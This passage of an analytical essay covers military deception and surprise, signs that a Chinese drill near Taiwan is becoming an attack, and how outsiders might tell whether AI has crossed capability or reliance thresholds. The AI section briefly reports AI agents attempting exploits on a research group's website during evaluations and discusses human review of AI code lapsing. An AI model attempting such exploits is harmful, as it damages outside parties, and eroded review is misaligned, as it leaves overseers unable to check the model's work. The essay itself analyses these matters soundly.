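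The ruse's effect is hard to judge because Israeli military intelligence already thought war unlikely, and because much of the evidence comes from Egypt, which has reason to take credit. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* dates the start of the deception to 26 October 1972, almost a year before the attack, and says it had political, media and domestic parts. Egypt's defence ministry has since published some of its handwritten war files. Egyptian Streets' *Egypt's Ministry of Defense Releases Rare Records About October War* (2024) reports that the files emphasise the media's role in the preparations, which supports at least the media part of Ahram Online's account.

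Israel had itself used a similar ruse in 1967. Over the weekend of 3–4 June it sent several thousand soldiers on leave. Its new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, who still held the post in October 1973, said publicly that Israel would rely on diplomacy for now. On 5 June Israel destroyed nearly all of Egypt's air force on the ground.

The withdrawal that Russia announced on 15 February 2022 was easier to expose, because observers could count the troops near Ukraine.

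### Whaley's figures on deception and surprise

Whaley collected cases from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. He called a case strategic if it affected the victim's mobilisation, deployments or overall strategy, and tactical if it mainly concerned commanders in the field. The last column of the table gives the defender's casualties for each casualty the attacker suffered. It leaves out the most extreme tenth of the cases.

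| | Strategic cases | Tactical cases | Casualty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 49 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Surprise only | 11 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Deception only | 7 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Neither | Not collected | Not collected | 1.1 |

Deception went with surprise in 49 of 56 strategic cases, or 88 per cent. This doesn't show how much difference deception made, because Whaley looked for operations that involved deception or surprise. He added 53 operations with neither for comparison. With those included, surprise occurred in 88 per cent of operations with deception and 36 per cent of those without it. But the second figure depends on how many comparison cases he added, and would have been about 6 per cent if he had added 500.

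The casualty figures are more informative, though they don't prove that deception caused the difference. A commander who plans a good deception probably plans the rest of the attack well too. Historians may also be more likely to record a deception that worked.

*Stratagem* is an even poorer guide to how common deception is. Deception appears in 84 per cent of Whaley's strategic cases, but he chose them partly because they involved it. *Military Deception in Focus*, a later study in the Journal of Information Warfare, took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of operations. Whaley's own figures suggest that the rate varies with the kind of operation. He found deception in 85 per cent of landings from the sea and 40 per cent of land operations, and suggests that planners used it for landings because a failed one is so disastrous.

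In Whaley's explanation of how deception works, a victim who sees only one course of action open to the deceiver will prepare for it. A second plausible course reduces the victim's chance of guessing correctly from certainty to one half. Each further one reduces it by less but takes just as much effort to invent. An exercise is therefore a convenient cover, because it supplies a ready-made second explanation. Whaley's ideal, though, is to leave the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong" rather than guessing.

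### When to use a deception

Grabo observes that few governments practise elaborate deception in peacetime. Deception works best for governments that others have come to trust, and frequent lying would destroy that trust, so a government has to choose when to use a good deception.

*The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats this as the same problem a government faces with a double agent, a cracked code, a new weapon or a sudden change in its standard procedures. Using any of them usually risks revealing it, so a rational leader may let small opportunities pass and wait for a larger one.

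A simplified version of this reasoning needs four quantities. Let *s* be the gain from using the trick now, and *V* the value of still having it next year. Let *q* be the chance that it will still work after being used, and *r* the chance that it will still work after a year of being saved. Using it is worth *s* + *qV*, and saving it is worth *rV*. The government should use it when

*s > (r − q) × V*

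Suppose a government has a trick that works only once and, if unused, has a 90 per cent chance of still working the next year. In nine years out of ten the government faces a small dispute, where the trick would gain it 10, and in the tenth it faces a crisis, where the trick would gain it 200. If the government waits for the crisis, having the trick is worth about 105. Keeping it for another year is worth 90 per cent of that, so the government should not use it for a gain of less than about 95. It will therefore behave honestly in every small dispute and deceive in the crisis. If the trick had only a 20 per cent chance of surviving each year, the government should use it at once, even for a gain of 10.

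A long record of honesty about minor matters is weak evidence of honesty about a major one, as the Warsaw Pact's exercise announcements showed in 1968. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. This may be because an opponent gains more by faking activity that satellites will see when analysts trust the satellites more.

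Whaley found that the same few ruses worked repeatedly, even on victims who knew about them, which complicates this argument. If a used trick had an 85 per cent chance of working again, the threshold in the example would fall to just under 10, and the government should use the trick in small disputes too. Deception would then be common, and analysts would have more chances to study it. The argument for saving a trick applies better to fragile resources, such as a double agent, than to a false announcement of an exercise.

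### Defences

Analysts should prefer indicators that an attacker can suppress only by weakening its attack. An army that leaves its bridging equipment behind to avoid notice may be unable to cross the first river. Moving whole divisions is also hard to hide, but exercises and bluffs involve it too. A good indicator must therefore also be rare in peacetime, and few indicators meet both conditions.

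Analysts are also more likely to detect preparations if they watch several indicators that an attacker would have to hide separately. Suppose the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of hiding each of four preparations. If all four depend on one cover story, the analyst has a 20 per cent chance of seeing through it. If each needs its own deception, and these succeed or fail independently, the chance of detecting at least one preparation rises to 59 per cent. In 1973 Egypt could have its newspapers report that reservists were going home, but it had much less control over the Soviet Union, which was flying families out of Cairo, and it could hardly hide the bridging equipment its troops were bringing to the canal.

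Such incongruities can expose a deception even if each item has an innocent explanation. Grabo particularly distrusts a government that becomes friendlier while its forces grow. In 1945 Soviet officials were almost cordial to the Japanese ambassador in Moscow while trains carried troops east to attack Japan's army in Manchuria. In November 1956 Soviet officers opened talks with the Hungarians about withdrawing troops, on the eve of the assault that crushed Hungary's revolt. Grabo advises analysts to list first only what they know to be true or learned from sources with no reason to deceive them, and then to test everything else against that list. Above all, she advises them to keep watching the weapons and troops.

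Whaley proposes studying the fakes. When analysts discover that a row of tanks is made of wood, they usually remove it from the map, and he found no maps that showed the pattern of the fakes. If thirty dummy tanks stand in the south and none in the north, the opponent may be trying to draw attention to the south. Analysts can then check whether rumours and troop movements also point there.

These methods may not be enough. Whaley found that deceivers nearly always succeeded, however skilled their victims were. He blamed the lack of a practical method for detecting deception, but had not tested the one he proposed. An analyst who expects deception may also reject the true report and keep the false one. Grabo therefore recommends, as a last line of defence, keeping forces ready whatever the analysts conclude. She argues that if the American fleet had routinely dispersed from Pearl Harbor, it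 would have survived even though nobody expected the attack.

### Bluffers also deceive

Grabo treats the discovery of a deception as a warning in itself, because an opponent with no hostile plans would have little reason to deceive. But a government bluffing for concessions may also deceive, for example by parking dummy tanks in the open or spreading rumours of an invasion date.

However, a bluffer usually wants to look strong, while an attacker may gain from looking weak, as in Slantchev's model of hidden strength. A fake withdrawal would undermine a bluffer's threat but help an attacker surprise the defender. The table applies this difference to the same 1,000 deployments as before, again with invented figures.

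| | Attack | Coercive buildup | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in 1,000 deployments | 20 | 80 | 900 |
| Share with a false withdrawal | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| Cases with a false withdrawal | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Share with dummy tanks on display | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Cases with dummy tanks on display | 4 | 40 | 45 |

A false withdrawal raises the probability of an attack from 2 to 38 per cent. Dummy tanks raise it only to about 4 per cent, but raise the probability of a coercive buildup from 8 to 45 per cent. Analysts who recorded both simply as "deception" would lose most of this information.

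The distinction isn't perfectly reliable. A bluffer may pull back a few units, and exaggerate how many, so that the other side can agree without humiliation. An attacker may exaggerate its strength somewhere other than the real point of attack, as Israel did in 1967 when it led Egypt to expect any attack in the southern Sinai. Some attackers encourage the victim to believe they are bluffing, so that it thinks it still has time to negotiate. Whaley found this ruse before Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Israeli attack of 1967.

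## Telling a Chinese drill from an attack on Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since August 2022 its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have held six large announced drills around the island, and in November 2026 they held what Taiwanese officials describe as an unannounced seventh. No attack followed any of them.

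This record offers only limited reassurance. If each drill had a 10 per cent chance of turning into an attack, seven in a row would still end without one nearly half the time. A more useful guide is what China would have to do before an attack that it doesn't do before a drill.

### Culver's list

The best-known answer is *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (Culver, 2022). John Culver retired from the CIA in 2020 after 35 years of work on East Asia. He assumes that the attack would be a full invasion and that the war could last for years, probably against the United States as well.

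| Preparation | When Culver expects it | Costly, perishable or hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in missile and rocket production | At least a year ahead | Costly, but the weapons keep for years |
| Halt to discharges from the forces | 6 to 12 months ahead | Cost grows each month; easy to reverse |
| Stop to most routine training; maintenance of nearly all major equipment | 3 to 6 months ahead | Perishable, since skills fade and serviced equipment wears again |
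| National mobilisation, including the seizure of civilian ships, trains and lorries | At least 3 to 4 months ahead | Very costly; the lost trade is gone for good |
| Capital controls, sale of assets abroad, export bans, rationing | As war approaches | Very costly and hard to reverse |
| Blood drives, field hospitals near embarkation points, fuel units at civilian ports, hidden command posts | No date given | Blood is perishable; the army can pack up the rest |
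| Cancelled leave and a general alert | No date given | Cheap at first, tiring if it lasts |

He also expects Chinese leaders to prepare the public for austerity and tens of thousands of deaths.

National mobilisation is the strongest sign of preparation for an attack. China has not ordered one since 1979, when it last fought a major war, and factory workers and journalists would notice it at once. The sale of foreign assets is also good evidence, because a hurried sale loses money, but a government that expected sanctions for some other reason might sell too.

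The halt to discharges is weaker evidence of a coming attack. Culver notes that China imposed one in 2007, while pressuring Taiwan before elections, and no war followed. Blood drives are also weak evidence, unless thousands of units of red cells then reach hospitals beside the embarkation ports.

A stop to training is easy to misread. Zhang (2026) reports in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* that Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell to a three-year low in the first half of 2026, while coastguard patrols increased. Someone using Culver's list might have taken this for the expected pause, but flights then recovered, reaching 294 in November, the highest monthly total of the year, according to Connell (2026) in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*.

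The number of flights also seems to vary with political events. It averaged four a day in the week around November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and fell to zero on the day Taiwan held local elections. A drop in flights would be worrying mainly if China's navy and air force were also sending most of their ships and aircraft for repair.

In October 2022 Culver argued that if China were planning a war for 2024, as some Americans predicted, many of these preparations would already be under way, and they weren't. No war came in 2024, but this correct forecast of peace did little to test his reasoning, as with the CIA's trials in the 1970s.

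### How the drills have changed

China held the August 2022 drills in response to a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. It announced them on the evening she arrived and named six closure areas around the island, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2022). The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning from the First Phase of the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2022) records that the PLA fired 9 to 11 ballistic missiles, at least one of them over Taiwan, and practised laying and clearing mines.

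China published no map of exclusion zones for the April 2023 drill, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* (2026). Most of the later figures in the table come from *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) and the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025).

| Drill | Reported size | Notable activity |
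|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 9 to 11 ballistic missiles | Missile flight over Taiwan |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | | Three-day patrol operation beforehand |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | 46 naval vessels over two days | Followed President Lai Ching-te's inauguration |
| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | 153 flights | Followed Lai's National Day speech |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | 135 flights, 38 naval vessels | Rockets fired at mock-ups of a Taiwanese gas terminal |
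| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | 201 flights, 18 naval vessels | Port blockade; 27 rockets fired into nearby waters |
| Unannounced, November 2026 | Over 100 vessels across the region | Simulated attacks on cities and foreign forces |

China gives less public notice of its drills than it did in 2022, when it gave more than a day. In December 2025, according to *Creeping Closer* by Reed, Connell and Walberg, the Chinese command announced the Justice Mission exercise between 7:30 and 8:00 in the morning and reported simulated strikes about an hour later. It did give a day's warning of the live firing. Chinese state media called the exercise a "cold start", but Taiwan's defence ministry said it had noticed unusual activity several days earlier.

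The drills have also moved closer to Taiwan. Five of the eight zones in December 2025 overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, and one came within five nautical miles of land. Chinese ships stayed outside territorial waters, but ten rockets landed within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan, the closest on record.

Sources disagree about whether the drills have grown. Reed and colleagues write that they have, while Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, judges the December force broadly similar in size to earlier ones. The naval figures support Tang's view. Adding the daily counts gives about 32 naval vessels for Justice Mission, against 46 for the May 2024 drill. The content changed more. No aircraft carrier took part, but a large Type 075 amphibious assault ship did for the first time, and the PLA reportedly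 rehearsed landings and air assaults as well as a blockade.

Analysts disagree about whether the November 2026 activity was a single exercise. A Taiwanese security official said that fleets from three regional commands had worked together on a larger scale than in Justice Mission (Lee and Blanchard, 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). Morris, M'Ba and Ho also treat it as one of China's largest exercises (2026, *PLA Watch #27*). But Yang thinks it was probably several overlapping operations (2026, *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*).

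If the three fleets were following one plan, they were practising the kind of command they would need in a war. If they just happened to be at sea at the same time, the number of ships means much less. Having so many ships at sea was also not new. Lin and colleagues report that more than 100 Chinese naval and coastguard vessels were at sea across the region in early December 2025. Relatively few of the ships in November 2026 were near Taiwan, and Connell puts the daily average there at about eight naval vessels.

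### Warnings that a drill could become an attack

In October 2024 a senior Taiwanese security official said that China was building its capacity to turn drills into a conflict (Taipei Times, 2024). Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has warned that China could launch a major operation under the "fig leaf" of an exercise. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him on the resulting "erosion of strategic and tactical warning". In March 2025 Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that the switch from exercise to combat might not take as long "as we used to think".

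By June 2026, Koo was saying that the warning time was getting shorter, though he gave no figure in hours or days (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening*).

These officials have reasons to sound worried, because Taiwan's government wants a bigger defence budget and the opposition controls the legislature. But the drills support part of what they say. A force that can begin a large exercise an hour after announcing it could also begin some kinds of attack quickly, though not necessarily an invasion. In August 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry reported that China still lacked the capability for an amphibious assault and that its recent drills around the island had all centred on a blockade (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby*).

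### Is an attack too large to hide?

Culver argues that the scale of an invasion would rule out strategic surprise. The PLA would have to carry out the largest and longest-range amphibious invasion in modern history and assume that American forces would quickly join the defence. He accepts that President Xi Jinping might be tempted to gamble on a quick collapse, but thinks Russia's failure in Ukraine has probably made Beijing more cautious.

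This last point is the weakest part of his case, because French analysts reasoned much the same way about Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Culver's argument from geography is stronger. Russian troops could drive across the border, but Chinese troops would have to board ships. Even if China's leaders expected little resistance or planned badly, they would need a great many vessels, loaded at ports that satellites can photograph.

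Culver's argument does not extend to smaller attacks, and he doesn't claim it does. He criticises people in Washington for assuming that invasion is China's only military option, and lists others: a blockade, an economic quarantine and the seizure of Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast. He thinks these probably could not force Taiwan to surrender, but China might use them to force negotiations. These operations, like the raids and air strikes discussed earlier, need few of the preparations on his list.

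China could begin a blockade with ships already near Taiwan. Five or six of its warships are almost always there, according to Semafor's *Taiwan announces combat drill*. The Institute for the Study of War points out that China wouldn't need enough ships to patrol every restricted zone, because many civilian ships and aircraft obey navigational warnings. The warnings for the Justice Mission drill affected 857 international flights. In a blockade, the institute expects the coastguard to intercept merchant ships and call it law enforcement, while the navy keeps foreign forces away.

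For a blockade, what the ships do and how long they stay may be more informative than what they bring. The Justice Mission zones expired on 30 December, and coastguard vessels were pulling back the next day. If China kept renewing its warning zones, or its coastguard detained a real cargo ship bound for Kaohsiung, Taiwan's largest port, those actions would be hard to explain as training, but by then the blockade would have begun.

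A missile campaign would produce even fewer visible signs. In December 2025 the PLA fired its rockets from Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, using launchers that can also carry a ballistic missile with a range of 500 kilometres, enough to reach all of Taiwan from China's coast. Live ammunition is usually a good sign that an army is doing more than training, but it is a normal part of these drills. The quantity might still help, since a campaign would need far more than the 27 rockets fired in December.

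The amount of warning before a blockade or missile campaign also depends on what Chinese leaders expect the United States to do. If they thought a blockade would lead to war with the United States, they would have good reason to build up munitions, protect their money abroad and disperse their forces first, and much of Culver's list would apply. If they expected the Americans to stay out, they could skip most of the list.

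China could also start with a blockade or missile strikes and mobilise for an invasion afterwards. The preparations Culver describes would then still give months of warning before a landing, but they would come too late to warn of the start of the war.

### Ferries and landing barges

An invasion would need more ships than a navy normally keeps for landings, so Culver expects China to commandeer car ferries and cargo ships. Because these ships are used in ordinary trade, their existence is little evidence of a planned attack. Seeing them in drills is only slightly stronger evidence, since crews need practice whether China has chosen a date for an invasion or only wants to be able to launch one.

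In September 2023 and September 2024, vehicle-carrying freighters took part in landing drills in Dacheng Bay, in Fujian. The Straits Times' *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* (2026), a Reuters report, describes another drill there. Satellites first spotted it on 1 November 2026, and it was still under way on 27 November. Eight civilian vessels, including four barges, repeatedly assembled and took apart a floating bridge about 800 metres long. The analysis firm ingeniSPACE saw no purpose-built bridging equipment. Its chief operating officer, Jason Wang, said the method would let the PLA bring heavy equipment ashore at more places along Taiwan's coast.

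A senior security official said the drill was routine, though later in the year than usual, and that barges would be "live targets" in wartime. That is a fair objection to using them in the first hours of an invasion, but they would be more useful once the PLA had suppressed the defences, or against a lightly defended island.

The number of vessels helps to distinguish a drill from preparations for an attack on Taiwan. Culver describes a leaked transcript of a 2022 mobilisation exercise in Guangdong, a single coastal province, that involved almost 1,000 ships. The Dacheng Bay drill involved only eight vessels. But the official said it was designed to practise the "swift seizure of small islands", and eight vessels might be a substantial part of the force used to seize a small island.

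Ferries would be a much better indicator if they disappeared from many commercial routes at once and stayed away. Their owners would lose income every day, passengers would complain, and gaps would appear in the schedules. If military fuel units then set up at the same ports, training would be an unlikely explanation. Crews can switch off their ships' tracking signals, so analysts would also need photographs of the berths.

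### How much notice Taiwan expects

In *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense tells legislators that the armed forces monitor "key indicators" of PLA activity and share intelligence with foreign partners to prevent a sudden attack. The passage does not identify the indicators. Culver thinks the US government would publish evidence of invasion preparations, as it did almost four months before Russia attacked Ukraine.

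The expected notice therefore ranges from months for an invasion to perhaps hours for a drill that turns into a blockade or missile attack. Taiwan had a few days' notice that something was coming before Justice Mission, but the same activity might have preceded an attack.

Taiwan has responded by preparing for an attack with very little warning. In June 2026 its forces held five days of drills in switching quickly from peace to war, and some of their exercises now start from a scenario in which a Chinese drill suddenly becomes an attack. The defence ministry has told legislators that every unit can respond without waiting for orders, according to Station HYPO's *Taiwan says its military can respond rapidly to any sudden Chinese attack* (2025).

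This makes Taiwan less dependent on interpreting each drill correctly, but it tires its forces. The ministry believes China's almost daily operations are partly meant to wear them out by keeping them on alert. Responding fully to every drill helps China do this, but if Taiwan responds to fewer of them, it may be slow to react if a drill turns into an attack.

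## Signs that AI has crossed a threshold and is not only being tried out

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also hold something like exercises. They test each new system on practice problems, let a few employees use it, or run it alongside the people whose work it might take over. If an outsider learns that a company's AI wrote a million lines of code last month, the code may have come from a trial or from real use, much as an armoured division near a border may be there for an exercise or an attack.

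The more serious possibility, that AI has crossed a threshold, takes two forms. A *capability crossing* occurs when a system becomes able to do something consequential outside trials, such as breaking into a bank's network. A *reliance crossing* occurs when an organisation comes to depend on a system for such work, which would stop or get much worse without it.

An AI system can be capable of a task without anyone relying on it for that task, and the reverse is also true. A system might be able to break into banks although nobody has asked it to. A hospital might rely on a system that reads X-rays badly because its managers think the system reads them well. Reliance is therefore direct evidence of what managers believe, but only indirect evidence of what the system can do.

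### Where the military comparison fails

Grabo's principle that actions flow from decisions helps little in detecting a new AI capability. Developers train a system on data and then test it to find out what it has learned, so an ability can appear without anyone having decided on it. Even a spy on the company's board might not know about the ability. Reliance on AI is closer to the military case, since a manager can decide to disband a team of reviewers. But reliance can also grow without a decision, if a hundred engineers each start checking the AI's work a little less.

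The change may also be gradual, whereas an army crosses a border at a particular hour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's Claude models led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. No single day in that period marked the crossing, so analysts can only check whether the share has passed a level set beforehand. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of this kind, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits.

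An AI system can cross a threshold while it is still being tested. If it proves an unsolved theorem during a test, the proof is real, unlike an attack simulated with blanks in a military exercise. Tests can also affect outsiders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three events in October 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attempted exploits on the group's website. Another organisation was evaluating the agents at the time.

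A government that is bluffing usually wants to look strong, while one preparing to attack may want to look weak. An AI company can have reasons to exaggerate its capabilities and to keep quiet about them at the same time, because it has to impress investors and customers without alarming regulators or helping competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower AI development. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was then winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

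Finally, Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 removed any doubt about its intentions, but there may be no comparable event to show that AI has crossed a threshold. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and saw a great deal of private data. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

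The likelihood ratio still applies here, comparing how likely a sign is if AI has crossed a threshold with how likely it is if AI is only being tried out. The ratio depends on which threshold the analyst has in mind, just as the value of a military indicator depends on the attacker's plan.

### Costly safeguards and restraint

A company that believes its system has become dangerous has more reason than one running an ordinary trial to spend money on protecting the system, weaken it, or pause work. Treating these steps as signs that AI has crossed a threshold is an inference from the military cases. The companies described below gave other reasons for their actions.

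In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's rules required such protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make these weapons. According to its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do so. It applied the protections because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out.

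A developer may add protections before it knows whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, just as a cautious commander may set up a field hospital when the chance of war is only 5 per cent. In an invented example, a developer adds protections to 95 per cent of the models that have crossed the threshold and to 30 per cent of those that haven't, because its tests can't always tell them apart. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, so news of the protections would raise a 10 per cent chance of a crossing to about 26 per cent. The earlier tests' failure to rule out the danger is more informative than the protections that followed, and outsiders who have read about those tests should not count the protections as separate evidence.

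The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some of its model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

The removal shows that Moonshot thought the skill could cause harm, or wanted to be seen acting responsibly. The scores are much better evidence that the model crossed a capability threshold. They also show that the removal undid only a small part of the change, since the weakened model was still far ahead of its predecessor. In November Moonshot published the weights. A company can't recall weights once others have copied them, so Moonshot probably did not regard the remaining skill as catastrophic. An analyst who recorded only the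 removal would have missed the release, which is harder to reverse.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision the same day. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

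Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic could still lose customers as a result of the delay.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied, in effect, that the delay was not the only sacrifice, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. An ordinary gap between training runs would not explain the reassignment.

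The delay resembles the withdrawal that Russia announced in February 2022, which observers could test by counting troops. To test the delay, they would have to see what Anthropic's computers were doing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the visit.

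Even if Amodei describes the delay accurately, it concerns a model that did not yet exist. It is fairly good evidence that Anthropic expects its next model to need better protection, but weak evidence that any present model has crossed a threshold. Amodei also has another motive for showing restraint. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and presents Anthropic's own steps as showing that the company believes in those principles.

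### Reliance that is hard to undo

One proposed sign that an organisation has moved beyond a trial is that it gives up its old way of working. During a trial, it usually keeps the old way in case the new one fails, but it has much less reason to keep paying for both once it relies on the new one. Suppose an insurer gives an AI system to 200 claims handlers, who check every decision it makes. The insurer could end this trial in an afternoon. If it dismissed 180 of the handlers and gave up their offices, it would need months to recruit and train replacements. This sign is also inferred from the military cases, in which irreversible steps were better evidence than steps that took few resources.

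Firms also dismiss staff when business is bad, and some may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. An analyst should therefore check whether the amount of work has stayed the same. If an insurer cuts its staff to 20 handlers and still settles as many claims as before, somebody or something else must be doing the work, though it may be a contractor abroad rather than AI.

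Human review is harder to judge than staffing. A manager who orders engineers to stop reading the AI's code before it goes into use can withdraw the order the next day, but review may be impossible to restore in practice. If an AI has produced twenty times as much code as the engineers used to write, they can't read it all, and after a year perhaps none of them understands how it works. *Comprehension Audits* points out that none of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI have published covers whether staff understand the work. It also compares changes in human review with evidence of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026.

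By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). The laboratory therefore seemed to rely on AI to write code, but much less to decide what to write.

A planned interruption would test reliance more directly. If a company switches off a system for two weeks and its work continues at the same speed, it was not relying on the system much. Amodei says that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. *Comprehension Audits* mentions an earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues to make such a lag mandatory. Both proposals are safety measures, and using the lag to test reliance is an inference from them. The test would be imperfect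 because researchers could keep using the previous model, so it would show only what the new model added to their work.

Organizations can also come to rely on AI before it is able to do the work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Other employers may have lower standards or easier tasks, but a company that dismissed its staff because of the index could have made a mistake.

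### Results that cannot be staged

The best evidence that a system can do something is that it has done it under conditions where nobody could have faked the result. In Jervis's terms, such a result is an index because it is integral to the ability it shows. For example, a company can't make a proof checker accept an invalid proof, though it can stage a demonstration by choosing an easy problem, hiding its failures or having a person help.

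Proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a mathematical argument. The best known is Lean. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. The program accepts the proof only if each line follows from the ones before, so a reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

OpenAI produced a series of such results in the last months of 2026. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45 per cent came with proofs that a computer can check. In November OpenAI released a disproof, verified in Lean, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a well-known problem about paths along the edges of many-sided shapes. Early in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major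 open problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean.

These results would be almost impossible if AI were still only being tried out on mathematics that people already knew how to do, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. AI's crossing of a capability threshold in mathematics is about as well established as any in this field. Such proofs would be much weaker evidence if the solutions were already in the training data, because a model could then have repeated them.

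After the checker has accepted a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem and find out how much people contributed. It also helps to know how many attempts failed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

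Whether a 9 per cent success rate is high enough depends on the task. A theorem needs only one valid proof and a hacker needs only one way in, so a system that succeeds once in eleven attempts can matter a great deal in mathematics or hacking. For tasks like these, a single verified success can show that the system has crossed the threshold. The same success rate would make a system useless for flying aeroplanes, so for tasks like flying or medicine analysts need a long record with very few failures.

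Few other fields have anything like Lean. A company can count how many drugs its AI has designed, but has to wait years to learn whether they work. AI research lies in between, because developers can quickly measure a new model's scores but find it harder to tell what caused an improvement.

### Spending commitments

In the military cases, expensive preparations were informative when only a state that was going to fight could recover the cost. AI companies' spending rarely meets this condition. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing. The company must expect AI to become far more valuable, or at least think the chance is worth the price. But it would make the same commitments whether its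 systems had already crossed a threshold or it only hoped they would in 2029.

Data centres also last for years and can serve many purposes, so a company whose research disappoints can still sell the computing power. The largest spending figures are therefore among the weakest evidence that AI has crossed either threshold, just as buying tank-carrying lorries is weak evidence of a planned attack.

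Shorter contracts are better evidence about the present. Anthropic blamed a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Few companies would pay extra for computing power unless they needed it right away, just as few armies send perishable supplies such as platelets forward long before a battle. But ordinary customers may have created that need, so the contracts are evidence of heavy use and not necessarily of a new capability or of reliance. The comparison with military supplies is an inference, and Anthropic did not present its contracts as an indicator.

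### AI research as a test case

The threshold that many AI companies and their critics watch most closely is in AI research, where progress might speed up a great deal if AI systems could do most of the work of designing better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

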